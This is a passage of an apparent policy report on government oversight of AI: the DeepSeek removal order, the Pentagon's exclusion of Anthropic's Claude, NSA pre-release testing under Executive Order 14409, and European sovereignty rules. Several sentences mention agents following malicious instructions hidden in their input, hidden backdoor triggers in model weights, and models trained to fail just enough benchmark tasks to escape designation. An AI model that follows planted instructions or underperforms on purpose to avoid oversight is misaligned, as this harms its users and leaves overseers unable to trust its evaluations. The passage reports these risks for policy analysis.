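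The delay matters because an agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its work. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Agencies presumably received the order earlier, but a small software supplier might not have known that it needed to ask its customer to apply. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days.

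CISA decides on exceptions to the ban, so a civilian agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product needs its written approval. CISA's advice on AI agents, by contrast, leaves each organisation to judge its own risks. The approval requirement gives CISA power over how the government uses AI, but only for products that Mullin has already banned.

### Do the reasons apply to a model on a local server?

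Not all the reasons in Mullin's order apply to every way of using DeepSeek. A federal employee who types a question into the DeepSeek app sends it to a server in China. An agency can also download the model's weights and run it on its own computers, with no connection to the company. The table shows which reasons would apply in each case.

| Stated reason | Specific to Chinese jurisdiction? | Relevant to other hosted models? | Relevant on an isolated local server? |
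|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' infrastructure, and DeepSeek's servers are in China | Yes | Only if China can reach the host | No |
| Creating an account reveals personal information and may allow tracking of users | No, though China's access makes it worse | Yes | No |
| Prompts may transfer sensitive data to China | The destination is, the transfer is not | Yes, since every host receives its users' prompts | No |
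| Researchers found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app | No | Yes, if their apps are also badly made | No, if nobody uses the app |
| The models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |

Johnson makes a similar distinction, noting that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. The first reason is the strongest against the app. A government has good grounds for keeping its employees' questions away from a rival state's intelligence services without waiting for proof that those services have read any, because by then the damage would be done.

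Only the last reason clearly applies to a local copy, and the order says only that the models "may" contain malware. Some file formats for weights can carry hidden programs that run when someone opens the file. Safer formats store only numbers, and an agency can require them. A secret trigger planted in a model is harder to deal with, because inspecting the weights won't reliably reveal it.

There was also better evidence about the model's behaviour. In September 2025 NIST's AI testing centre reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Running the model locally doesn't fix this, because an agent that reads emails from the public can still follow a stranger's malicious instructions even if no data goes to China.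 However, this is a reason to set a minimum standard of resistance to such instructions for every model, including American ones, and a later DeepSeek model might meet it.

The law requires the Council to consider less intrusive measures, and an obvious one is to permit only isolated local copies. The order's summary of risks doesn't explain why this wouldn't be enough. A defender of the order could answer that a complete ban is much easier to enforce, because it is hard to check whether dozens of agencies have isolated their copies, and most of them failed to apply CISA's cloud settings on time.

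The order leaves out another complaint that American agencies had about DeepSeek. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models to train their own. If true, this harms American developers, but it doesn't make DeepSeek's products more dangerous to their users, so it would have been a weak basis for an order meant to protect federal systems.

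### Products built on DeepSeek

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The clearest example is a company that adapts DeepSeek's weights to summarise legal documents and sells the result under its own name. Its customers may not know where the model came from. The order also seems to cover an American firm that hosts an unmodified DeepSeek model on American servers.

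Other cases are less clear. A company might train its own small model on answers from DeepSeek's model, without using any of DeepSeek's weights. Its programmers might have asked a DeepSeek chatbot to help write an accounting program that contains no AI. Read literally, "developed using" could cover both, though removing the accounting program would do little for security. A cautious agency will probably ask suppliers to promise that they haven't used DeepSeek for anything, which is simpler than deciding which uses count.

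Private companies and individuals may otherwise go on using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reported. Those that work for the government, however, have to deal with a standard contract clause, set out in the FAR's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023). (The FAR is the rulebook for federal purchasing.)

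Suppose a contractor processes benefit claims for a civilian agency and uses the legal summariser to read appeals. The clause forbids the contractor to use a product covered by such an order in carrying out the contract. If the order came after the agency invited bids, the ban applies only once the agency adds the order to the contract. Even before then, the contractor must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If it finds the DeepSeek order, it must search its own records for any use of a covered product, but it doesn't need to commission an audit. If it has used one, it must report the product and its supplier within three business days, and explain within another ten business days how it will prevent a repetition.

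The contractor must put nearly the same clause in all its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial software. The company that makes the summariser may never have dealt with the government, but the contractor will now write to ask which model it uses. The company could lose the customer by answering truthfully, but a false answer could put it in breach of contract.

The clause's ban covers only the contractor's work under the federal contract, so the contractor may keep using the summariser for a private insurance company. National Law Review contrasts this with Section 889, an earlier law against Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers, under which a company's use of the banned equipment can be a problem even outside its government work. The summariser's maker may still switch to a different model for all its customers to avoid maintaining two versions.

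The order comes closer to passing the four-part test than the joint guidance does. No law lets DHS decide which model a private software company builds on. "Don't use DeepSeek" is concrete enough for an outsider to check in most cases, and companies that ignore it risk losing federal business. But evidence that companies have changed their products is missing. Some agencies, including the Commerce Department, had already blocked DeepSeek on their own, so the order's effect on government computers may be smaller than it looks.

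Even if that evidence appears, the de facto regulator would be DHS more than CISA. CISA contributes to the Council's work and decides on exceptions, but Mullin, a politician, chose to issue the order.

### How the Czech Republic and Australia dealt with DeepSeek

More than a year earlier, in February 2025, Australia and then South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers. The secretary of Australia's home affairs department, a senior civil servant, issued a direction under the government's protective security rules. It required departments to find and remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems and devices, and to prevent anyone from reinstalling them. The direction didn't apply to private companies or to some government-owned corporations, such as the postal service.

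The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, published a formal warning about DeepSeek's products in July 2025. Organisations under the Czech cybersecurity act, including hospitals and energy companies, have to take such a warning into account when they assess their risks, and adopt suitable protection, although NÚKIB can't use it to ban a product for everyone. NÚKIB rated the threat as high, so a hospital that wanted to keep using DeepSeek had to explain to the agency's inspectors how it had dealt with that threat. At about the same time, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration.

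| | United States | Czech Republic | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Homeland Security secretary, on the Council's recommendation | NÚKIB issued the warning, the government the ban | Secretary of the home affairs department |
| Who had to act | Civilian agencies, and contractors through their contracts | Organisations under the cybersecurity act, and the state administration | Federal departments and similar bodies |
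| Locally run models | No exemption in the order | Warning exempts open models cut off from DeepSeek's servers | No separate treatment |
| Published reasons | Summary of risks with references | Detailed explanation of data collection and Chinese law | Short statement that the risk was unacceptable |

NÚKIB's exemption fits the evidence best. The Czech agency was mainly worried about the data DeepSeek collected, the weak protection of those data in transit and the company's subjection to Chinese law, and none of these concerns applies to a model that never contacts DeepSeek. NÚKIB could be more precise partly because a warning lets each organisation work out its own protection, whereas the American and Australian officials wanted a rule that thousands of offices could follow without much thought.

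Of the three measures, NÚKIB's warning is the best example of regulation by a cybersecurity agency. The agency made the decision itself, gave its reasons and affected companies outside government. It acted under a law, though, so it was legally a regulator of those companies' cybersecurity rather than a de facto one. Australia published the least evidence. Its direction relied on an unpublished analysis of threats and risks, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were worried about local copies of the model or hadn't considered them.

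### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American supply-chain law can also affect a domestic company that nobody suspects of working for a foreign state. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

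In January 2026 the head of the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, told his officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors when they use Claude for Pentagon work.

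Hegseth didn't need a recommendation from the Council, because the 2018 Act gives the head of each agency a separate power to exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases, on the advice of the agency's own purchasing and technology chiefs. The U.S. Code again provides for notice to the supplier and 30 days to respond. Anthropic learned of the decision by email the day after Hegseth made it.

The dispute began over how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over the model's security. No cybersecurity agency issued the designation, and neither CISA nor the NSA had to find a flaw in the model. But the government used a supply chain security law, and the consequence for Anthropic was much the same as for DeepSeek.

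Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one of those laws was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case under the 2018 Act on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Two of the three judges upheld the exclusion, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors was a security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

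The two rulings are formally consistent because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk broadly, as the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. The older defence purchasing law refers to an "adversary", a term much harder to apply to an American company openly disputing a contract.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk. An army has reason to worry about this, because a developer could change an AI system to refuse certain tasks, and a commander who relies on it may find out only when those tasks are urgent. But every developer that updates its own models has this ability, and the Pentagon buys from several of them. Anthropic differed from the others because it had stated its limits in advance and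 refused to give them up. A customer can plan around a limit written into a contract much more easily than around a secret one.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major decisions that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose at a rehearing.

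### Is this just a customer's choice?

The government's best defence is that every customer may decide what to buy. A hospital that doesn't trust a supplier can buy from another without a law or a public hearing. A government that holds its citizens' tax records has at least as much reason to be careful, and taxpayers would be angry if it kept a dangerous product to be fair to the manufacturer. On this view, a lost contract isn't a penalty, since DeepSeek can still sell to American companies and Anthropic can still sell Claude to almost everyone.

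This argument is persuasive when the government chooses a product for its own offices. It justifies most of the DeepSeek order, and it would have justified ending Anthropic's contract. The Pentagon wanted a model without certain limits, Anthropic didn't want to sell one, and the two could have stopped doing business with each other.

The defence is weaker when the government also decides what its contractors may use, because a company that makes missiles has few customers besides the Pentagon and the foreign governments that the US allows it to supply. Private customers impose similar terms. A car manufacturer may forbid its suppliers to use a certain steel, for example, but a supplier that objects can sell to another manufacturer. The Pentagon can reply that cancelling its own contract would not have been enough, since a contractor might build Claude into a system on which soldiers depend.

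The effects may also spread beyond government work, unlike those of an ordinary customer's decision to change suppliers. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggests that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The court's ruling doesn't require this, but a company may prefer it to checking which employee used which model for which customer.

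The defence fails most clearly when the government uses its purchases to punish someone. A private customer can drop a supplier because of the supplier's opinions, but the US constitution forbids the government to retaliate against people for their speech, even when it acts as a buyer. That was the basis of the San Francisco ruling. By contrast, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* warns that the Washington ruling could make contractors more cautious about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, objects that the decision leaves companies unsure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

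An AI developer reading the decision could reasonably conclude that it is safer to set no limits on military use. If developers do drop such limits, the Pentagon will have changed the terms on which companies offer AI without any law on the subject or any involvement by a cybersecurity agency. If supply-chain risk were defined more narrowly, to cover only hidden interference with a product, the government could still remove a compromised model but would handle disagreements about its use through ordinary contract negotiations.

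## Government testing of AI models before release

Purchasing rules and removal orders apply to products already on sale. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the government examine some AI models earlier, while only their developers have them. It gives the main decision to the director of the NSA, which is an intelligence service as well as a cybersecurity agency.

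### What the order provides

Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns the government's own computers. The part on unreleased models gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a test of the models' hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement with developers.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing models. One for hacking might count how many of twenty practice networks each model can break into, although the NSA's actual tasks are secret. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The order gives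 none of those consulted a veto.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. On a narrow reading, the director sets only the threshold, though somebody must also decide which models reach it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as giving the director both jobs. On either reading, the benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at explaining how to grow a dangerous virus.

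Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that receive the model early. The period is tied to those partners' access, and the order sets no date for public release. It also doesn't set a pass mark or explain what happens if testers find a serious problem near the end of the period.

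The government and the developer select the partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. A small bank with early access could look for security flaws in its systems before criminals have a similar tool. But partners also get a head start on their competitors, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

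The order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which ones need repair first and prevent duplicate reports. For example, five companies could use AI to scan the same free program and all report the same flaw to its two volunteer maintainers.

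Finally, one clause states that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause stops officials from citing that section as authority for a licence, which is weaker than the prohibition described in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Congress could still create a licensing requirement, and officials can still use other laws, such as those on exports, because the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

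### A hypothetical model, day by day

Suppose a developer has almost finished a model called Heron and wants to give it to twelve banks and software companies two weeks before everyone else. The table counts days from the first day of government access. Only the 30-day limit comes from the order, and the other dates are invented.

| Day | Step | Public | Classified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
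| 20 days before access | The developer asks whether Heron will be covered | Developers may ask while a model is still under development | | How soon officials must answer |
| The next two weeks | Officials run the benchmark | It measures advanced cyber capabilities | The tasks and the threshold | Whether Heron gets extra tools or several attempts |
| The day before access | The NSA's director designates Heron | Who decides, and after consulting whom | How Heron's score compares with the threshold | Whether the developer receives reasons or can appeal |
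| Day 1 | Government access begins | The 30-day limit, and a requirement for confidentiality and intellectual property protection | | Whether officials get a copy of Heron or log in to the developer's servers |
| Days 2 to 25 | Officials examine Heron | | | Which tests they run, and whether they may use Heron for anything else |
| Day 26 | Officials and the developer settle the list of partners | They choose together | | The criteria |
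| Day 31 | The twelve partners receive Heron | The 30 days are over | | Whether officials can ask for more time |
| Day 45 | Public release | The order requires no licence | | Whether officials can ask the developer to wait |

The 30-day limit applies to covered models, so it may not include the time officials spend deciding whether Heron is covered. In this example, the developer waits more than seven weeks from its first question to the release to partners.

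Much of the developer's risk lies in the last column. If the NSA received a copy of the weights, it could run Heron on its own classified networks, and the developer could not see what it was used for. If the NSA had only a login, the developer could record every request. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in its analysis of the order that the details of the promised protections were still to be negotiated, and advised developers to study them before taking part.

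If Heron had fallen short of the threshold, the developer could have released it immediately. But the developer might never have learned how close Heron came to the threshold, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

### An unpublished framework

The White House wanted developers to submit models before the new framework was ready. In June it called on Meta to join a voluntary review in which OpenAI, Google and others were already taking part (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In late July it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether participation was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

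On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. A White House official said that talks on the next steps were under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose models the government wants to test, had reviewed a draft, so they knew more about the rules than their smaller competitors did.

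Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One reported that he did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. By then the White House had told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exclusion is strange from a security point of view, because testing before release matters more for open models. If a hosted model does badly in a test, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it even after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The White House may have left open models out because many come from foreign developers, who are unlikely to send their work to the NSA.

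In early September Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued federal agencies over the missing information. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported an allegation that the administration might be using the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. No public evidence supports this, but publishing the framework would be an easy way to answer part of the allegation. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

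Three months later, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Axios journalist VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, although he approved of it. If officials can reject a model, the process isn't voluntary in any ordinary sense. But VandeHei didn't name the models, or explain what legal power officials had used or whether the developers had agreed.

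### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's most far-reaching known request concerned research inside AI companies, whether or not the research led to a product. It came from a discovery about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Cryptographers have long expected that quantum computers, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, will solve some of these problems, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics.

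While testing models they had not yet released, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered that some of the older encryption used on the internet was weaker than experts had believed. Both companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and NIST's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected, according to VandeHei. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

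Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that two unnamed sources had told Reuters all three companies paused. According to one of them, Anthropic had been on hold since October, and Google's research almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

The public heard about the discoveries on 2 December, but not about the NSA's request. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office had announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption and to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites commonly use. *Tech Giants Unite Behind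 US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the NSA did not specify which systems the discoveries affected. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster transition.

Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December, after The New York Times reported the request (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

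The companies did not mention a pause. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This would be an odd argument to endorse if they had stopped such research willingly. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast the next day that the government was right to make these decisions, because encryption was "a huge national security issue".

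The NSA may go further. According to sources cited by Geo News, it has shown companies proposed rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the NSA see significant findings first. The rules would also limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for people who work on its own secrets, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who could lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

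The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. One of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. This is a strong argument against a permanent restriction. A short pause is easier to defend, since it gives banks and websites time to change their encryption before anyone publishes or steals an attack. But it does not delay a Chinese laboratory that finds the same weakness independently, and it stops American researchers from learning which other systems need replacing.

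Executive Order 14409 does not provide for such a pause. The order deals with access to models, so a developer could comply fully while continuing to attack any cipher it chose.

### Is the testing really voluntary?

Ropes & Gray warned soon after the order that the new arrangements "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Critics can go further and call the testing formally voluntary but compulsory in practice. That is true only if refusing has serious consequences for a developer and developers take part to avoid them. It also matters whether a developer that objects can get help from a court.

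A developer that refuses testing has less chance of reaching hospitals and utilities through a government programme. Ropes & Gray expects such a developer to face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, particularly once its competitors have joined. The firm adds that popular voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care. If criminals used an untested model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer had turned down the NSA's offer to test it.

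Retaliation could do much more harm. The Pentagon excluded Claude over a dispute about military use, not a refused test, but every developer could see from the case how much damage an angry department can do. In June the administration also restricted the export of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model so abruptly that even parts of the NSA lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An executive who gets a call from the NSA will probably think of both cases even if the caller mentions neither. Still, there is no public evidence that officials have threatened anyone with such measures for declining a test.

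No developer is publicly known to have refused to submit a model under the August framework. Developers may fear the consequences of refusing. They may also find the tests useful, because the NSA knows about foreign hackers' methods that companies never see, and developers would rather learn of a dangerous ability before release than after. Meta is the closest to a counterexample. In June, it had not joined the earlier review, though several competitors had, and the only reported consequence at the time was public pressure from the White House.

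The pause in cryptography research is better evidence that the companies were compelled. They gave up weeks of work in a field where they compete fiercely, and two of them publicly endorsed an argument against slowing such research. But they may also have agreed that the results were dangerous. Knowing what happened to a company that refused would settle whether they were compelled, but no such company has come forward.

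A developer that wanted to resist would have limited legal options. The order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under it merely because officials kept a model for 40 days. It would have to rely on a signed agreement or some other law. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech, in a case about a New York official accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. Publishing mathematics is also a form of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged the licensing rules for publishing encryption code abroad. The court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

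Such a case would be hard to win. A company that agreed to a polite request would struggle to prove coercion, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The threshold is also secret, so a developer can't easily show that officials treated it worse than a competitor when it doesn't know what standard they applied to either.

The evidence so far supports calling the testing voluntary, with strong incentives to take part. The cryptography request comes closer to an order. On the four-part test, the NSA appears to have no general legal power over private research, and its request reportedly changed what three leading developers did. But nobody has shown that refusal carried a penalty, and the request was not a standard that outsiders could recognise, because for weeks they didn't know it existed. The benchmark also fails this last condition, since outsiders can't check which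 models reach a classified threshold. The NSA can therefore have more influence over developers than any joint guidance has and still not qualify as a de facto regulator.

### How much needs to be secret?

There are two reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret. A published list of hacking tasks would show attackers what the NSA considers possible and dangerous, and could reveal flaws that nobody has fixed. Developers could also game a published test, either by training a model on the tasks to raise its score or by training it to fail just enough of them to avoid designation.

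In her article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no independent expert able to catch mistakes. A badly designed benchmark might miss a dangerous model because testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. Officials could also apply the threshold unevenly, designating a model from a company they dislike while letting a similar one from a favoured company through. Because nobody outside the agency can check the tests or the results, the NSA could not prove that it had applied the threshold fairly, even if it had.

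Secrecy also gives large developers an advantage over small ones. A company that has submitted ten models can make a fair guess at the threshold from the results. A newcomer with its first strong model has no earlier results to learn from, and can't tell its investors whether to expect a delay. Ropes & Gray points out that these criteria will not go through ordinary rulemaking, in which a US agency publishes a proposal and the public comments on it.

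Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on the developers for money. The government would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners. Both suggestions are sensible, but centres that depend on Pentagon contracts may be more likely to catch a technical error than to accuse the Pentagon's own intelligence agency of favouritism.

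The argument for keeping test tasks secret doesn't justify keeping everything else secret. Driving examiners publish the faults that make a driver fail without announcing the exact route. The NSA could likewise describe in general terms what a covered model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. It could also report each year how many models it had tested and designated, and how long this took. The framework is the easiest to publish because it isn't classified. Officials can black out any confidential developer information in it and publish the rest.

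### An agency that both fixes and exploits flaws

The NSA is an intelligence service, so it has a reason to keep some software flaws secret so that it can exploit them. It faces the same conflict over weaknesses in common ciphers because its expertise in the mathematics of codes serves both its eavesdropping and its cybersecurity work, according to the NSA's *Research Overview*.

The best-known example is a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly exploited for more than five years before telling the company. By then someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool a month later. In May other attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across England because many computers still lacked the patch.

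Executive Order 14409 could create the same temptation on a larger scale. An unreleased model that is very good at finding flaws might find hundreds during its 30 days with the government. The NSA also has a say in the clearinghouse that decides which flaws to repair first. If the agency gets the first look at all significant cryptographic findings, it could learn how to read a rival's messages months before anyone tells the companies that rely on the same cipher.

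The NSA already uses advanced models for both of its jobs. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported in August that the agency was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A directive in June had also told defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. The NSA therefore has an interest in using the models it examines, and a developer might wonder whether the agency will use a report on a model's hacking skills to warn of risks or to choose tools for its own operations.

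The usual reply is that the NSA's experience of attack makes it a good tester, since someone who has never broken into a defended network will find it hard to judge whether a model could. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. That is probably too strong, since NIST's centre also tests models, but few organisations can match the NSA in cryptography. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, but still found it the most useful source of technical information on the December discoveries. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had posted one statement without technical details. Soghoian also understands that the experts who know more have had to promise secrecy.

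The December warning counts somewhat in the NSA's favour, because urging a quick move to stronger encryption made the agency's own eavesdropping harder in the long run. But the NSA couldn't have kept the weaknesses secret, since at least two companies had found them independently and wanted to act quickly. A flaw that only the NSA knew about would be a harder test of its priorities.

The US government also has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments weigh whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The NSA administers the process under public rules from 2017, which allow exceptions where agreements with outside partners restrict disclosure. Access to unreleased models comes with nondisclosure terms of this kind, so a flaw that a model finds during testing could conceivably fall outside the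 process.

The NSA's expertise is a good reason for it to help design and run the tests, but not for its director to have the final say or for the testers to be free to use the results for spying. The order allows these roles to be separated, because it makes access subject to appropriate "use" requirements. A developer could insist that the NSA use a submitted model only for evaluation and report any flaws it finds to the software's maker within a fixed time. If the agency later wanted the model for intelligence work, it could buy access under a separate contract.

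## Sovereignty over data, suppliers and access

The arrangements between American developers and the NSA also affect governments and companies abroad, which have no say in them. European officials usually call this a problem of "sovereignty", a word they also use for disputes about where a cloud company stores data and who owns the company. A measure that settles one of these matters may not resolve the others.

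### Four meanings of sovereignty

A country can be sovereign over AI in at least four ways:

- Control over data: only the country's own courts and officials can force anyone to hand over its data.
- Control over suppliers: the country can make suppliers follow its rules and keep out those it doesn't trust.
- Assured access: nobody abroad can cut the country off from a technology it relies on.
- Independent evaluation: the country can find out what a model does without help from the developer or another government.

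ANSSI's cloud scheme, SecNumCloud, gives France strong control over its most sensitive data. But when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, French experts had to rely on other people's tests. Campus Cyber (2026), a French centre where companies and public bodies collaborate on security, judged that the model's leap in hacking ability was probably real, though it wanted an independent European check. Its evidence included tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

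Britain has the reverse problem. Its institute is good at evaluating models and had early access to Mythos, but in June a US order led Anthropic to switch off its successor, Mythos 5, for everyone. The institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The EU has considerable legal control over suppliers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to the most advanced general-purpose models, fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the European market. But the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The power to withdraw a model also doesn't help a hospital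 obtain one that the developer refuses to sell to it.

A company that downloads a model's weights and runs them offline controls its data and can keep using that version indefinitely. But it can't make a foreign developer fix a flaw, and it may not have staff who could find one.

### SecNumCloud's ownership rules

Most of SecNumCloud concerns ordinary security, but in 2022 ANSSI added rules about who owns and controls the provider. The provider must have its registered office, head office and main place of business in the EU. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of its capital or voting rights, and together such shareholders may not hold more than 39% or appoint most of the board. The provider must also keep customers' data in the EU, and a foreign company that supplies its technology must have no way to read that data.

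ANSSI was worried about laws such as the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever the companies store it. Keeping data in France therefore doesn't solve the problem if a US company owns the data centre. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent.

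French government policy steers state bodies towards SecNumCloud for particularly sensitive data, and American companies have changed how they sell to reach those customers. Google supplies its cloud technology to S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales. S3NS received its SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025. Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini.

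ANSSI's limits on who may own a cloud company are a better example of de facto regulation than the joint guidance. No law gives ANSSI a general power over ownership, but it set precise percentages, and firms have set up new companies to meet them. The pressure to comply comes from the French state's choice of where to put its data, since firms that don't meet the limits lose sensitive government work.

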